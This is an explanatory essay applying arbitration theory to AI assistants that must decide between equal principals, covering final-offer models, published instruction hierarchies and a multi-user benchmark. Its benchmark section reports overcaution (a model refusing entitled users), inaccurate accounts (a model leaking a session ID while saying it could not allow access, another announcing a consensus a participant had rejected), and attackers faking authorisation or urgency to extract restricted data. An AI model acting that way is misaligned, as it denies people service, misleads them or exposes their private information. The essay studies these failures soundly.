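# What arbitration design teaches about AI deciding between principals who disagree

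## Arbitration and the AI system with several principals

In arbitration, a third party imposes a binding result on parties who have failed to agree. Its best-studied use is in pay disputes. Unions and public employers in North America have relied on it heavily since the late 1960s, and economists have worked out in some detail how the arbitrator's rules affect the bargaining beforehand.

A principal is a person or body whose instructions an AI system should act on. An assistant that a whole hospital or university shares has many principals, and sooner or later two of them will want things that cannot both happen. Often one has higher authority, and a rank rule (follow the more senior principal) settles the matter. If the two are equals, and the institution leaves the decision to the assistant and treats it as final, the assistant is arbitrating.

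### Basic terms

A mediator is a third party who may propose terms but cannot impose them. In the early 1970s, New York City and its unions disagreed over vacations, sick leave and overtime for more than 120,000 employees. A mediator reduced the open issues from over 200 to 30 before a panel with the power to decide heard the case, as Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Interest Arbitration in the Public Sector* (1974).

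Interest arbitration settles disputes over new terms, such as next year's pay. Downie (1979), in *The Behavioural, Economic and Institutional Effects of Compulsory Interest Arbitration*, distinguishes these from "rights" disputes, which concern the meaning of an agreement already in force. A police union that wants an 8% raise next year has an interest dispute with the city. An officer who thinks her current contract entitles her to overtime for a day in court has a rights dispute. Rights disputes are easier to hand to an outsider because there is a signed text to interpret. A 1968 Canadian task force, which Downie cites, objected to compulsory interest arbitration on this ground, because it imposes terms the parties never accepted instead of holding them to terms they signed.

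Arbitration comes in two main formats. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may impose any result. If the police union asks for an 8% raise and the city offers 4%, the arbitrator can award 5.5% or any other figure. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one party's last offer unchanged. Professional baseball uses this format for salaries. In 1974 the player Reggie Jackson asked for $135,000, his club offered $100,000, and the arbitrator picked Jackson's figure. A year later Jackson asked for $168,500 against an offer of $140,000 and lost. *Final Position Arbitration and Intertemporal Compromise* (Dworkin, 1977) describes both cases.

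The Michigan Legislature's *Compulsory Arbitration of Labor Disputes in Police and Fire Departments* (1969), since amended and still in force, combines all of this. It starts with mediation. If 30 days pass without agreement, either side may demand binding arbitration, except in a dispute over the meaning of an existing contract. Each side then submits its last offer on every economic issue, and for each issue a three-member panel must adopt the offer that better fits a list of factors, such as the city's ability to pay and wages in comparable communities. The panel may write its own terms on the remaining issues. Before any award, its chair can send the parties back to bargain for up to three weeks.

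### Why arbitration spread where strikes were illegal

In *Interest Arbitration*, Gershenfeld recalls a long period when management, labour and neutral arbitrators all opposed making interest arbitration compulsory. They thought it improper for an outsider to dictate the terms of an agreement, and they expected bargaining to decline if one could.

Public employment led some American states to adopt compulsory arbitration. During the 1960s many states gave public employees some right to bargain collectively, and strikes followed. Stieber (1968), in *A New Approach to Strikes in Public Employment*, cites a federal count of 142 government work stoppages in 1966, more than three times the number in 1965. No state wanted to permit strikes by police officers or firefighters, but a ban alone leaves a union with little to bargain with. Geare (1988), in *Final offer arbitration and the State Sector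 Act*, describes access to arbitration as compensation for the lost right to strike. The opening section of the Michigan statute also gives the strike ban as the reason police and firefighters need another binding way to resolve disputes. Gershenfeld counted about 20 states with compulsory arbitration laws in use by 1983, and 13 of those laws concentrated on police, firefighters or both.

Downie reviews other substitutes for the strike that governments had considered. Courts can order strikers back to work, but in 1974 Montreal's transit workers defied such an order, took a $50,000 fine and stayed out for more than a month. Legislatures can settle disputes themselves, though politicians rarely want the task and could not handle many cases. Governments can seize the struck service, but this tends to help whichever side prefers things as they are. In a "statutory strike", employees keep working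 but lose part of their wages, while the employer loses part of its revenue. Miami's bus drivers and their company tried a voluntary version in 1960, but it broke down when passengers began tipping the drivers. Arbitration, by comparison, was simple to run and always ended the dispute.

### Stevens's proposal

The objection that arbitration would ruin bargaining remained. If both sides expect the arbitrator to compromise between them, each has a reason to withhold concessions and keep its stated position extreme (the chilling effect). Stevens (1966) proposed a way to avoid this effect in *Is compulsory arbitration compatible with bargaining?*, and most later theory starts from that proposal.

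Subbarao (1978), in *Final-Offer-Selection VS Last-Offer-by-Issue. Systems of Arbitration*, sets out the reasoning. In ordinary bargaining, both sides face the threat of a strike, and a party gives way once disagreeing looks worse than accepting the other side's terms. Where the law forbids strikes, the parties can threaten each other only with arbitration, so the pressure to settle depends on the risk that the award will be worse than a settlement they could have had. That risk is small if the arbitrator can compromise. Stevens therefore proposed requiring the arbitrator to choose one side's offer or the other, which he called, in a phrase Dworkin quotes, "a technique for imposing a cost of disagreement". Each side then risks having its opponent's offer imposed, and it can reduce that risk by making its own offer more reasonable or remove it by settling.

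Dislike of risk can give both sides a reason to settle before arbitration. Suppose a city has offered 5%, the union wants 8%, and the city's negotiator thinks the arbitrator is equally likely to choose either. The average of the two outcomes is 6.5%. If the city's negotiator dislikes risk, she might still sign at 6.6%, paying slightly more than the average to avoid it. A union negotiator who dislikes risk as much might accept 6.4%. Both would then prefer any settlement between 6.4% and 6.6% to arbitration.

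Stevens brought the idea to academic attention but was not the first to have it. Geare reports that conciliation boards in several British industries occasionally used final offers after 1860, and that a Toronto engineer, Val Scott, proposed a version in 1964. Scott did not care whether the awards were just or pleasant, because the purpose was to frighten people into agreement. Other supporters compared the procedure to a hydrogen bomb hanging over the bargaining table, so terrible that nobody would let it go off.

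Geare argues that final-offer arbitration can only produce worse awards than conventional arbitration, because a conventional arbitrator can adopt one side's offer when it is best and compromise when it is not. The case for the final-offer rule therefore has to rest on what happens before the arbitrator is involved. The same tension between good awards and deterrence arises when several issues are open at once, and the rules must say whether the arbitrator chooses between whole packages or decides issue by issue. Geare thinks the logic of deterrence favours whole packages, because the parties have more to fear from them. But Stevens warned against them, according to *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2018), because the arbitrator might have to choose between two extreme packages, neither of which would work.

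### A good procedure is one that people seldom use

Stevens's reasoning implies that an arbitration procedure is better the less often parties resort to it, which Powers describes as a paradox. Farber and Katz (1979), in *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*, treat this as a common test of any procedure for settling disputes. They reason that every bargaining relationship has features only the parties fully understand, which an outsider's award may miss but the parties' own settlement can take into account. The usual measure is the dispute rate, the share of negotiations that end without a voluntary agreement.

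By this test, some early systems did well. In New York City, Anderson counted 239 negotiated contracts and only 15 panel awards in the first 27 months of the city's arbitration law. In baseball, where about 500 players a year were eligible for arbitration, Dworkin found 28 awards in 1974 and 14 in 1975. Elsewhere, arbitration was much more common. In *Negotiator Behavior Under Arbitration*, Bloom and Cavanagh (1987) put the long-run rate at 15 to 30 percent of cases in states with compulsory arbitration, and found no notable difference between states with conventional and final-offer rules.

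Such counts need care because Anderson chaired the agency that ran the New York system, and many of those 239 contracts might have settled under any rules. Anderson also quotes Herbert Haber, a former director of the city's labour relations office, who said he feared arbitration more than a walkout and attributed this to "fear of itinerant philosophers making judgments on policy determinations". The panels Haber had in mind were free to write their own terms, so an unpredictable conventional arbitrator can evidently frighten a negotiator too. This suggests that uncertainty matters at least as much as the format.

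The standard also assumes that negotiated settlements are better than imposed awards, which is disputable. If imposed awards are just as good, there is no reason to prefer a procedure that people avoid. Geare considers the superiority of bargaining unproven and points out that employers and unions in New Zealand have each favoured arbitration at some times and opposed it at others, depending largely on who was in the stronger position. Farber and Katz's point about private knowledge is the better argument for the assumption, and it is stronger the more the parties know that the arbitrator does not.

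### Two department heads and a computing budget

In a simple example, two department heads of equal rank, A and B, share 100 units of computing budget for the coming quarter. The AI assistant they share must set x, the number of units that go to B. A gets the remaining 100 − x, so A wants x to be low and B wants it to be high. No one above them has said whose wishes should prevail, no earlier agreement fixes the shares, and the organisation will carry out whatever figure the assistant sets.

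This is about as simple as an interest dispute can be, because only one number has to be decided and every unit that B gains, A loses. Farber and Katz model the same situation, in which two parties divide a pie of fixed size and an arbitrator divides it for them if they can't agree.

The assistant's "fair figure" is the value of x it would choose as arbitrator if it were free to choose any number, after weighing factors such as project plans, past usage and deadlines. Calling the figure fair doesn't mean it is just. The heads can only estimate it in advance. Suppose both think it is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

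The heads' best guess is an even split. They think the assistant is as likely to favour one of them as the other, and that large departures from 50 are much less likely than small ones. The standard deviation measures how unsure they are. If the same situation arose 100 times, they would expect the fair figure to fall between 40 and 60 about 68 times, between 30 and 70 about 95 times, and above 70 only about twice. These chances form a bell-shaped curve with its peak at 50. With a standard deviation of 2, the curve would be narrow and the heads could predict the figure almost exactly.

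The spread describes what the heads do not know about the evidence and about how the assistant will weigh it. The assistant itself might produce the same figure every time for the same evidence. Powers gives a reason to expect a bell shape in such cases. An arbitrator who forms an opinion by sampling many pieces of data is in effect averaging them, and averages tend to follow a normal distribution. The curve has no end points, so it allows impossible budgets below 0 or above 100, but with these numbers the chance of that is less than one in a million. Giving both heads the same estimate is a bigger simplification, because real department heads may each expect the assistant to see things their way.

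The two formats now give different results from the same opinion. Suppose A has asked for x = 40, B has asked for x = 60, and the assistant's fair figure is 53. Under the conventional format, an assistant that follows its own judgment sets x at 53. Under the final-offer format, it must choose 40 or 60, and if it takes the offer nearer to its fair figure, as in the standard models, it chooses B's 60. If B had asked for 70, A's offer would have been nearer, and x would have been 40 instead of 60.

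The heads could also agree on the figure themselves and give the assistant a joint instruction. They may well know things the assistant doesn't, such as that B's largest project is about to slip by a month or that A's team could get by with less than it has asked for. Whether they share this information depends on whether they expect to do better by talking or by leaving the decision to the assistant.

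Bloom and Cavanagh list three decisions that negotiators face under arbitration: whether to settle, which arbitrator to choose, and what position to put forward. The heads have only one assistant, so they don't choose an arbitrator. If they know how the assistant will decide, how does that change what they ask for and whether they talk to each other first?

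## Conflicts that rank settles and conflicts that need a decision

The two department heads need an arbitrator only because neither outranks the other. If B were A's manager, the assistant could follow B's instruction without forming an opinion on project plans or deadlines. A would also have no reason to moderate a request, because the assistant would use B's figure however reasonable A's was. Arbitration theory applies to the conflicts that rank doesn't settle.

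A rank rule settles a conflict if someone who knows the organisation's rules can name the winner knowing only who the two people are and what subject their instructions concern. If that person also needs to know what each side wants and why, the conflict needs a decision.

Some conflicts need a decision because the principals are equals, like A and B. Others need one because each principal has authority over part of the matter. For example, a hospital's head of nursing may set the rotas while its finance director sets the overtime budget, so a rota that needs extra overtime falls under both.

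Applying a rule that ranks the principals is close to settling a rights dispute, because who has authority is already established. When no rule covers the matter, the assistant is deciding an interest dispute.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a factory's production manager tells the assistant to run a metal press tonight, and the safety officer tells it to keep the press idle until a technician has inspected the guard. If the factory has given the safety officer the final say on whether machines are fit to run, the assistant follows the officer's instruction without having to weigh it against the manager's. This holds even though the manager is more senior, because the rule ranks the two people by subject, not job title.

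The case gets harder if the manager and the officer agree to an inspection but disagree about its length. A basic check takes one hour, a full one takes eight, and the factory's rules allow either. The manager is in charge of output and the officer of inspections, but the length of an inspection also affects output. The assistant now has to weigh lost production against reduced risk. It may even have to decide which kind of conflict it faces. The manager will call it a scheduling matter, the officer will call it a safety matter, and the description the assistant accepts will largely determine the result.

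A default rule can resolve a conflict between equal co-owners without a decision from the assistant. Suppose two sisters each own half of a bakery, and one tells the assistant to renew the lease on their second shop while the other tells it to let the lease lapse. If their partnership agreement requires both signatures on any new commitment, the lease lapses. This default ranks neither sister above the other, but it favours the one who wants the smaller business. It also works only where doing nothing is possible, so it would not help the department heads, who have to divide their budget somehow.

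A company can outrank its customer for one purpose and be the customer's equal for another. An airline instructs its assistant to offer vouchers and never cash refunds, and a customer whose flight the airline cancelled asks for cash. The airline runs the service and is responsible for it, so its instruction outranks the customer's on what the assistant may offer. That doesn't settle whether the airline owes the customer money. If both had agreed to let the assistant rule on the claim, it would be arbitrating and would have to treat them as equals, because ranking the airline higher would decide every claim in the airline's favor in advance.

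### How Anthropic and OpenAI rank instructions

The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models mainly cover conflicts like the airline's, between a business that deploys a model and a person who uses it.

Anthropic's rules for how its model Claude should behave are in a constitution. In announcing it, Anthropic named three kinds of principal: itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Operators can adjust and restrict what Claude does within Anthropic's limits, and Claude should help users within the operators' limits. The order is not strict, because users keep some protections that no operator can remove. In the airline's case, Claude should at least tell the customer that it can't help with a cash refund, so the customer can try elsewhere.

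The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 also covers conversations with several users. An operator may tell Claude how to prioritise them and give each one authority over a different area, such as project design for one and resources for another. Anthropic compares these arrangements to the norms of complex human organisations. Dividing authority this way works well in the safety officer's case if the operator has clearly defined each user's area. The comparison is less helpful when the operator has given two users equal authority. A human organisation usually sends such a dispute to a common superior, but in the department heads' case the superior has handed it to the assistant.

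OpenAI's Model Spec uses a "chain of command" to govern conflicting instructions. As OpenAI described it in March 2026, instructions come from OpenAI, developers and users, and each instruction has a level of authority that determines its priority.

The version that OpenAI (2025) published that October has five levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System rules, which also come from OpenAI, are next, followed by developers' instructions and then users' instructions. Guidelines come last, and a user can override them even implicitly. For instance, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Until September 2025, the top two levels had equal authority, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

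When two instructions are at the same level, the later one wins. This makes sense when one person changes her mind. Applied literally to A and B in a shared chat, it would set x at 40 when A writes at nine and at 60 when B writes five minutes later, so each head would do best by writing last. OpenAI probably had a single person in mind, because the message format in the same document marks a message as coming from a "user" but has no field for which user wrote it. Under the document's rule for clashes between two root principles, the model should default to inaction, which would not help the department heads either.

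OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A dispute between equals can easily be one of those situations. The updated chain of command, as outlined in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), is familiar. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI's short list of the changes, in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, covers context, memory, personalisation and oversight but not disagreements between users.

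Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice, so the rule about later messages may well remain. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

A published order of priority has no effect unless models learn to follow it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) describes an early attempt to teach this, in which Wallace and colleagues trained models to put privileged instructions, such as a developer's, ahead of text from less trusted sources. That training ranks the channels through which text reaches a model, so it doesn't help the model choose between conflicting instructions from two people who write through the same channel.

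### Muses-Bench

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, used a benchmark they call Muses-Bench to test how models cope when several people with different authority share one assistant. They first posted the paper that April and have since added newer models.

They start from the premise that developers train models to serve one user at a time. A typical training example contains one person's request and one good answer. A later stage rewards the answers people prefer, reducing those preferences to a single score. When several people share an assistant, their requests usually reach the model as one user message with names attached.

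Yang and colleagues describe the task with several principals as an optimisation problem. The assistant chooses the action a that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

from a set of permitted actions. U₁(a) measures how well the action serves the first person, given that person's authority and private information, and w₁ is the weight that person gets. The permitted set excludes any action that satisfies a junior person at the expense of a conflicting request from a senior one. It also excludes any action that reveals private information to someone without authorisation. The weights have to come from outside the model.

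The split between the department heads depends mostly on those weights. Suppose A's satisfaction is 100 − x and B's is x. With equal weights of 1, the total is 100 for every x, so the formula doesn't determine a split. If B's weight is even slightly larger, the total is highest at x = 100 and B gets the whole budget. The results are less extreme if each extra unit adds less satisfaction than the one before. For example, if satisfaction is the square root of the units received, equal weights give x = 50, and doubling B's weight gives x = 80. Before the assistant could use the formula, somebody would have to set the weights and measure how much each head values a unit, and A and B are likely to disagree about both.

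The benchmark avoids this difficulty by fixing the weights and the measures of satisfaction in advance. In its instruction-following scenario, two to ten people send requests at once, and the prompt tells the model to follow the person with higher authority when requests conflict. Authority runs from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a top executive. In one example, a chief executive wants to halt development of new models and announce this to the company, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog.

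Yang and colleagues score how well a model chooses which instructions to follow separately from how well it carries them out. They score the choice with F1, which is twice the number of requests the model correctly accepts, divided by the sum of the number it accepts and the number it should have accepted. If five requests are valid, and the model accepts four of them plus one it should have refused, the score is 2 × 4 / (5 + 5), or 80 out of 100. For execution, they calculate the share of checkable requirements, such as a 100-word limit, that the response meets.

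The access-control scenario puts the model in charge of restricted information, such as a salary database, with a list of the people who may see it. Others try to get the information by faking authorisation, claiming urgency or playing a role. The model's privacy score falls when it leaks information, and its utility score falls when it fails to serve someone on the list. In the meeting scenario, the model has to find a time that suits every required participant, and in half the cases participants reveal some constraints only when asked.

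Yang and colleagues ran 26 models. The table gives scores out of 100 for eight of them.

| Model | Choosing instructions (F1) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
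| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 68.2 | 88.4 | 99.6 | 60.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-IT | 83.8 | 57.9 | 91.3 | 78.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

A model can be good at choosing which instructions to follow and bad at carrying them out, or the reverse. Qwen3-4B-IT, a small open model, is much better at picking the right requests than at fulfilling them, while Grok-3-Mini often picks the wrong ones but executes well. GPT-5.2 chose badly, largely because it left out too many requests. It accepted fewer than half of those it could have honoured together and found the exact right set in only 11% of cases.

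The best models already score close to the maximum on choosing, and these scores will soon be out of date. According to Releasebot, OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026 and plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 23 December.

### Accuracy when instructions conflict

Nearly every model carries out users' instructions less accurately when they conflict. GPT-5.6-Sol's score falls from 94.2 when the instructions are compatible to 86.8 when they conflict. GLM-5.3, which has the best average across the whole benchmark, falls only from 94.2 to 91.2, while Claude-Haiku-4.5 falls from 86 to 62.

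Confusion about whom to obey may not explain every model's lower accuracy in the conflict cases. Yang and colleagues took those cases and gave four older models only the requests of the highest-ranking users, one user at a time. If the competing requests had caused the errors, accuracy should have recovered. It rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and by about 6 for GPT-4o-mini, but it hardly moved for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7 for Claude-Sonnet-4.5. For some models, the tasks in these cases may simply be harder, or the other people's requests may contain useful context. GPT-5.6-Sol was not among the four, so the cause of its fall is unclear.

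Spelling out the hierarchy more fully does not reliably help. In another version of the test, the prompt included a verified register of everyone's role and authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B's score rose by 7 points, while Claude-Sonnet-4.5's fell by 6. The changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were small enough to be due to chance.

One variant gives the most authority to the person with the most junior job title, and its prompt includes an explanation that authority follows ownership of the task. Three of the four models did as well as before. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it relied partly on titles despite the explanation. In the factory, a model that did this would sometimes side with the manager when the safety officer had final authority.

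### Privacy and coordination

An assistant that serves two principals may learn things that one doesn't want the other to know, such as how little A's team could manage with. In the benchmark, models generally protect restricted information less well as a conversation goes on. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, and Claude-3.5-Haiku's fell from 97 to 82 within five rounds. In one conversation, Claude-3.5-Haiku refused an unauthorised user's request, then gave out a valuable session ID when the user tried again, while still saying it could not allow access to the vault.

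Some models avoid leaks by refusing too often. GPT-5.2 has a perfect privacy score in the main test but a utility score of only 61.2, so many people entitled to the information did not get it. But when the attacker was the only person talking to it, GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of conversations. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its privacy score fell 20 points over a conversation with several people and only 7 when the attacker was alone. It would be hard to predict how either model would behave with two users from a test with one.

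The meeting scenario comes closest to a dispute between equals, because the participants have equal weights. Models also do worst on it, and even GLM-5.3 failed in a fifth of cases. Much of the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of several people. When Yang and colleagues let a single organiser speak for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 points in the four models they tested. The absolute scores are less reliable, because they depend on which language model plays the participants. Using a weaker one lowered success by 3 to 28 points.

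Some of the failures would be serious in an arbitrator. Llama-3-70B announced a consensus for Wednesday at 10:30 although one participant had already ruled out that time because of system maintenance. If the assistant did this to the bakery's owners, one sister would find out later that she had supposedly agreed to the other's plan.

### Obeying a hierarchy and weighing equals

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they test compliance with explicit policies and leave the weighing of people's preferences in general to future work. Authority levels determine the right answers in the instruction-following scenario, and a list of names determines them in the access-control scenario. A meeting counts as a success only if it suits every required attendee, so the model doesn't have to decide which of them loses. A model could get a perfect score on all of these tests and still judge poorly whether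 A or B has the better claim to the computing budget.

Suppose the two department heads appeared in the instruction-following scenario. The benchmark puts managers at level 6, so both would probably have the same rank, and the instruction to follow the higher authority would not help the model choose. There would also be no agreed answer to score the model against, because that would require a view about what x should be. A test could partly get around this by checking consistency, for instance whether the model sets the same x when the two heads swap places in the prompt. It could also measure how people bargain when they know who will decide, as arbitration researchers have done.

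Theorists have studied the weighing problem using multi-principal assistance games, in which a machine has to learn what several people want. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing rules based on hierarchy with consent mechanisms and negotiation protocols. They also want studies in real workplaces, since all their scenarios are synthetic. Crowd workers gave a sample of the access-control and meeting cases an average plausibility rating of 4.18 out of 5, but did not rate the instruction-following cases.

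Yang and colleagues also warn against copying the benchmark's hierarchy into real assistants, calling a fixed order of authority "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". In practice, they want authority to come from explicit policies that people can audit, based on factors such as who owns a task and who has delegated it. They also want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions. They argue that ranking by seniority alone risks reinforcing the power of people who already have it.

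Ranking everyone also has a practical drawback. An organisation could give each person a different rank so that rank settled every conflict. The department heads would then get an answer at once, but it would be the same whether B's largest project was urgent or had just been delayed by a month.

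## How the format shapes offers and the room for settlement

When A and B have equal rank, what they ask for depends on how well they can predict the assistant's decision. Suppose both know for certain that the assistant considers 53 fair. Under the conventional format, B refuses any settlement below 53 and A refuses any above it, so they either agree on 53 or let the assistant impose it.

The final-offer format also leads to 53. If A offers 50, B can win with any offer below 56. A would do better to offer 52, because B would then have to stay below 54 to win. B has the same reason to move toward 53, and the only pair of offers that neither head would want to change is 53 and 53.

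Vincent Crawford proved this in 1979, in what Powers calls the first theoretical model of final-offer arbitration. *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants* (Armstrong, 2004) shows that final offers also meet at the known figure when the parties dislike risk.

Crawford's result shows a weakness in judging procedures by their dispute rates. Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983) point out in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* that parties who know what the arbitrator will decide, and have to pay for arbitration, would never use it. They would accept that decision early to save the fee, and an outsider who saw a dispute rate of zero might wrongly conclude that the procedure had made bargaining work.

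### Why final offers stay apart

The heads in the running example are less certain, since their estimate of 50 has a standard deviation of 10. Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, and Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, showed that the fear of losing doesn't bring the two offers together under such uncertainty, contrary to what early supporters of final-offer arbitration expected. Both papers use a Nash equilibrium, here a pair of offers from which neither party could do better by changing only its own offer.

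Call A's offer a and B's offer b, with a below b. The assistant picks the offer nearer to its fair figure, so A wins if the fair figure is below the midpoint m = (a + b)/2. Let F(m) be the probability of that, and let f(m) be the height of the bell curve at m. If the heads are neutral to risk, they care only about the average award, which is

aF(m) + b(1 − F(m)).

Suppose B raises b by one unit. B then gets one more unit in every case that B wins, which is worth 1 − F(m) on average. But the midpoint also moves up by half a unit, so B now loses the cases in which the fair figure falls within that half unit. Those cases have a probability of about f(m)/2, and each one costs B the whole distance between the offers. At B's best offer, the gain equals the loss:

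1 − F(m) = (b − a) f(m)/2.

A faces the same trade-off when lowering a, which gives

F(m) = (b − a) f(m)/2.

The two right-hand sides are equal, so each head must win half the time and the midpoint must be 50. Putting one half into either equation gives b − a = 1/f(50). The height of a normal curve at its mean is 1/(σ√(2π)), where σ is the standard deviation, so the offers are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, or 1.25 on either side of the mean.

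With a standard deviation of 10, A offers 37.5 and B offers 62.5. With a standard deviation of 2, they offer 47.5 and 52.5.

B can't improve on 62.5. If B asked for 66.5, B's chance of winning would fall to 42% and the average award would fall from 50 to 49.7. If B asked for 58.5, B would win 58% of the time, but the average would again be 49.7. If the offers had been 45 and 55, however, B would gain by asking for more. Asking for 59 would raise the average to 50.9, because losing to an offer of 45 is not much worse than winning with 55. The closer the offers are, the less a party risks by asking for more, and this keeps the offers from meeting.

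The final-offer award is also more variable than the conventional one. It is always about 12.5 units from the mean, so its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is about 157. Under the conventional format, the award is the fair figure, which has a variance of 100. The ratio of the two variances is π/2, or about 1.57, for any standard deviation.

The final-offer rule makes some awards more extreme and others less so. Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, notes that it removes both the middle and the tails of the distribution of awards. In the example, the fair figure lies between the two offers about 79% of the time, and the award is then further from 50 than the assistant would have chosen. The rest of the time, the award is closer to 50.

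Conventional arbitration has no comparable equilibrium. If the assistant ignores the heads' requests and imposes its fair figure, the requests don't affect the outcome. If it gives the requests any fixed weight, each head gains by exaggerating. Suppose the assistant puts 80% of the weight on its own opinion and 20% on the midpoint of the two requests. B then gains one unit for every extra ten requested, without limit. Armstrong proves that offers diverge completely under such a rule, even if both parties are extremely averse to risk.

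### The contract zone

The average award is 50 under either format, so heads who care only about the average gain nothing by settling, unless arbitration costs them something. Heads who are averse to risk do have a reason to settle. A contract zone is the range of settlements that both parties prefer to arbitration. Farber and Katz derive its width from the worst settlement each party would accept.

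In Farber and Katz's model, a head who dislikes risk will give up rV/2 for certainty, where V is the variance of the award and r measures the head's risk aversion. A head with r = 0.02 would give up about one unit to avoid a coin toss that would add or remove 10 units.

B would therefore accept as little as 50 − rV/2. If arbitration also costs B the equivalent of c units in time and effort, B will accept c units less. If B is over-optimistic and expects the fair figure to average 50 + d, B will hold out for d units more. B's minimum is then

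50 + d − rV/2 − c.

If A has the same aversion to risk, faces the same cost and is equally over-optimistic in the other direction, A's maximum is

50 − d + rV/2 + c.

The width of the contract zone is the difference between the two:

rV + 2c − 2d.

With r = 0.02, no costs and no over-optimism, the zone under conventional arbitration is 2 units wide, from 49 to 51. If each head is over-optimistic by 2 units, the formula gives 2 − 4 = −2. There is then no settlement that both would accept, and the assistant has to decide.

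Only one head needs to dislike risk for there to be room to settle. If A is neutral and B has r = 0.04, the zone is still 2 units wide, but it runs from 48 to 50, so A does at least as well as the average award in every possible settlement. *Final-Offer Arbitration and Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (2007) uses risk aversion on at least one side to explain why more than 80% of the baseball salary negotiations that could go to arbitration end in agreement.

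The party that dislikes risk more is in a weaker bargaining position. Farber and Katz expected the union to be more risk-averse in most public disputes, because pay is its members' main income but only one of the city's expenses. In the budget example, if r is 0.04 for B and 0.02 for A, the zone runs from 48 to 51. B would need two thirds of the zone to reach 50, and with equal bargaining skill would get only 49.5. A procedure that relies on risk to encourage settlement therefore also shifts the terms, usually against the more cautious side.

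### Whether final offers leave more room to settle

The variance of 157 assumes offers of 37.5 and 62.5, which only risk-neutral heads would make. Heads who dislike risk make safer offers, so that variance can't be used directly in the formula. If it could, the final-offer rule would widen the contract zone from 2 units to about 3.1, as Stevens hoped.

When both parties are equally averse to risk, the equilibrium condition in Armstrong's paper puts each offer at a distance of

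ln(1 + r/f) / (2r)

from the mean, where f is the height of the curve there. With r = 0.02, this distance is 10.2, so the heads offer 39.8 and 60.2. The variance of the award drops to 103 and the contract zone shrinks to 2.05 units, barely wider than under conventional arbitration. Farber and Katz had already doubted that the final-offer format was riskier, since the parties control the offers.

The table shows how the comparison changes with the heads' risk aversion. It assumes a standard deviation of 10 throughout, no costs and no over-optimism. The formula rV slightly overstates the zone when an award can take only two values, so the last column uses the exact calculation.

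| Risk aversion r | Final offers | Zone under conventional format | Zone under final-offer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.8 and 61.2 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.02 | 39.8 and 60.2 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.05 | 41.9 and 58.1 | 5.00 | 3.21 |
| 0.10 | 43.7 and 56.3 | 10.00 | 3.70 |

Under the final-offer format, the zone in this example never gets much wider than 3.7 units, however much the heads dislike risk. They protect themselves by moderating their offers, which makes arbitration safer and gives them less reason to avoid it. Under the conventional format, they can't protect themselves this way if the assistant ignores their requests.

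Bazerman and Farber (1987), in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*, found the same pattern for wage disputes, using estimates of how professional arbitrators decide. At the lowest level of risk aversion they considered, the contract zone was 0.25 percentage points of pay under final offers and 0.20 under conventional arbitration. At an intermediate level, it was 0.74 points under final offers and 1.78 under conventional arbitration.

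They used these figures to test a popular explanation of disputes, that parties fail to settle because both expect to win. If that were the main cause, the format with the wider zone should produce more settlements, because parties could be more over-optimistic and still settle. But the studies they cite found more settlements under final offers, where the calculated zone was usually narrower. If those studies are right, over-optimism can't be the whole explanation, but Bloom and Cavanagh's comparison of states doesn't support them.

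Bazerman and Farber suggest that negotiators may hold back concessions for fear that the arbitrator will later use those concessions against them. Conventional arbitration would make this worse, because the positions that parties want to present to the arbitrator are further apart than under the final-offer rule. Another possibility is that the final-offer rule makes the danger of an extreme position obvious, while negotiators under the conventional format may not think about how their offers affect the award.

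Bloom and Cavanagh add that a contract zone is necessary for a settlement but doesn't guarantee one. Two heads who would both accept anything from 49 to 51 can still fail to agree because each insists on the end that favors them. Bargaining also takes effort, and a small gain may not be worth it.

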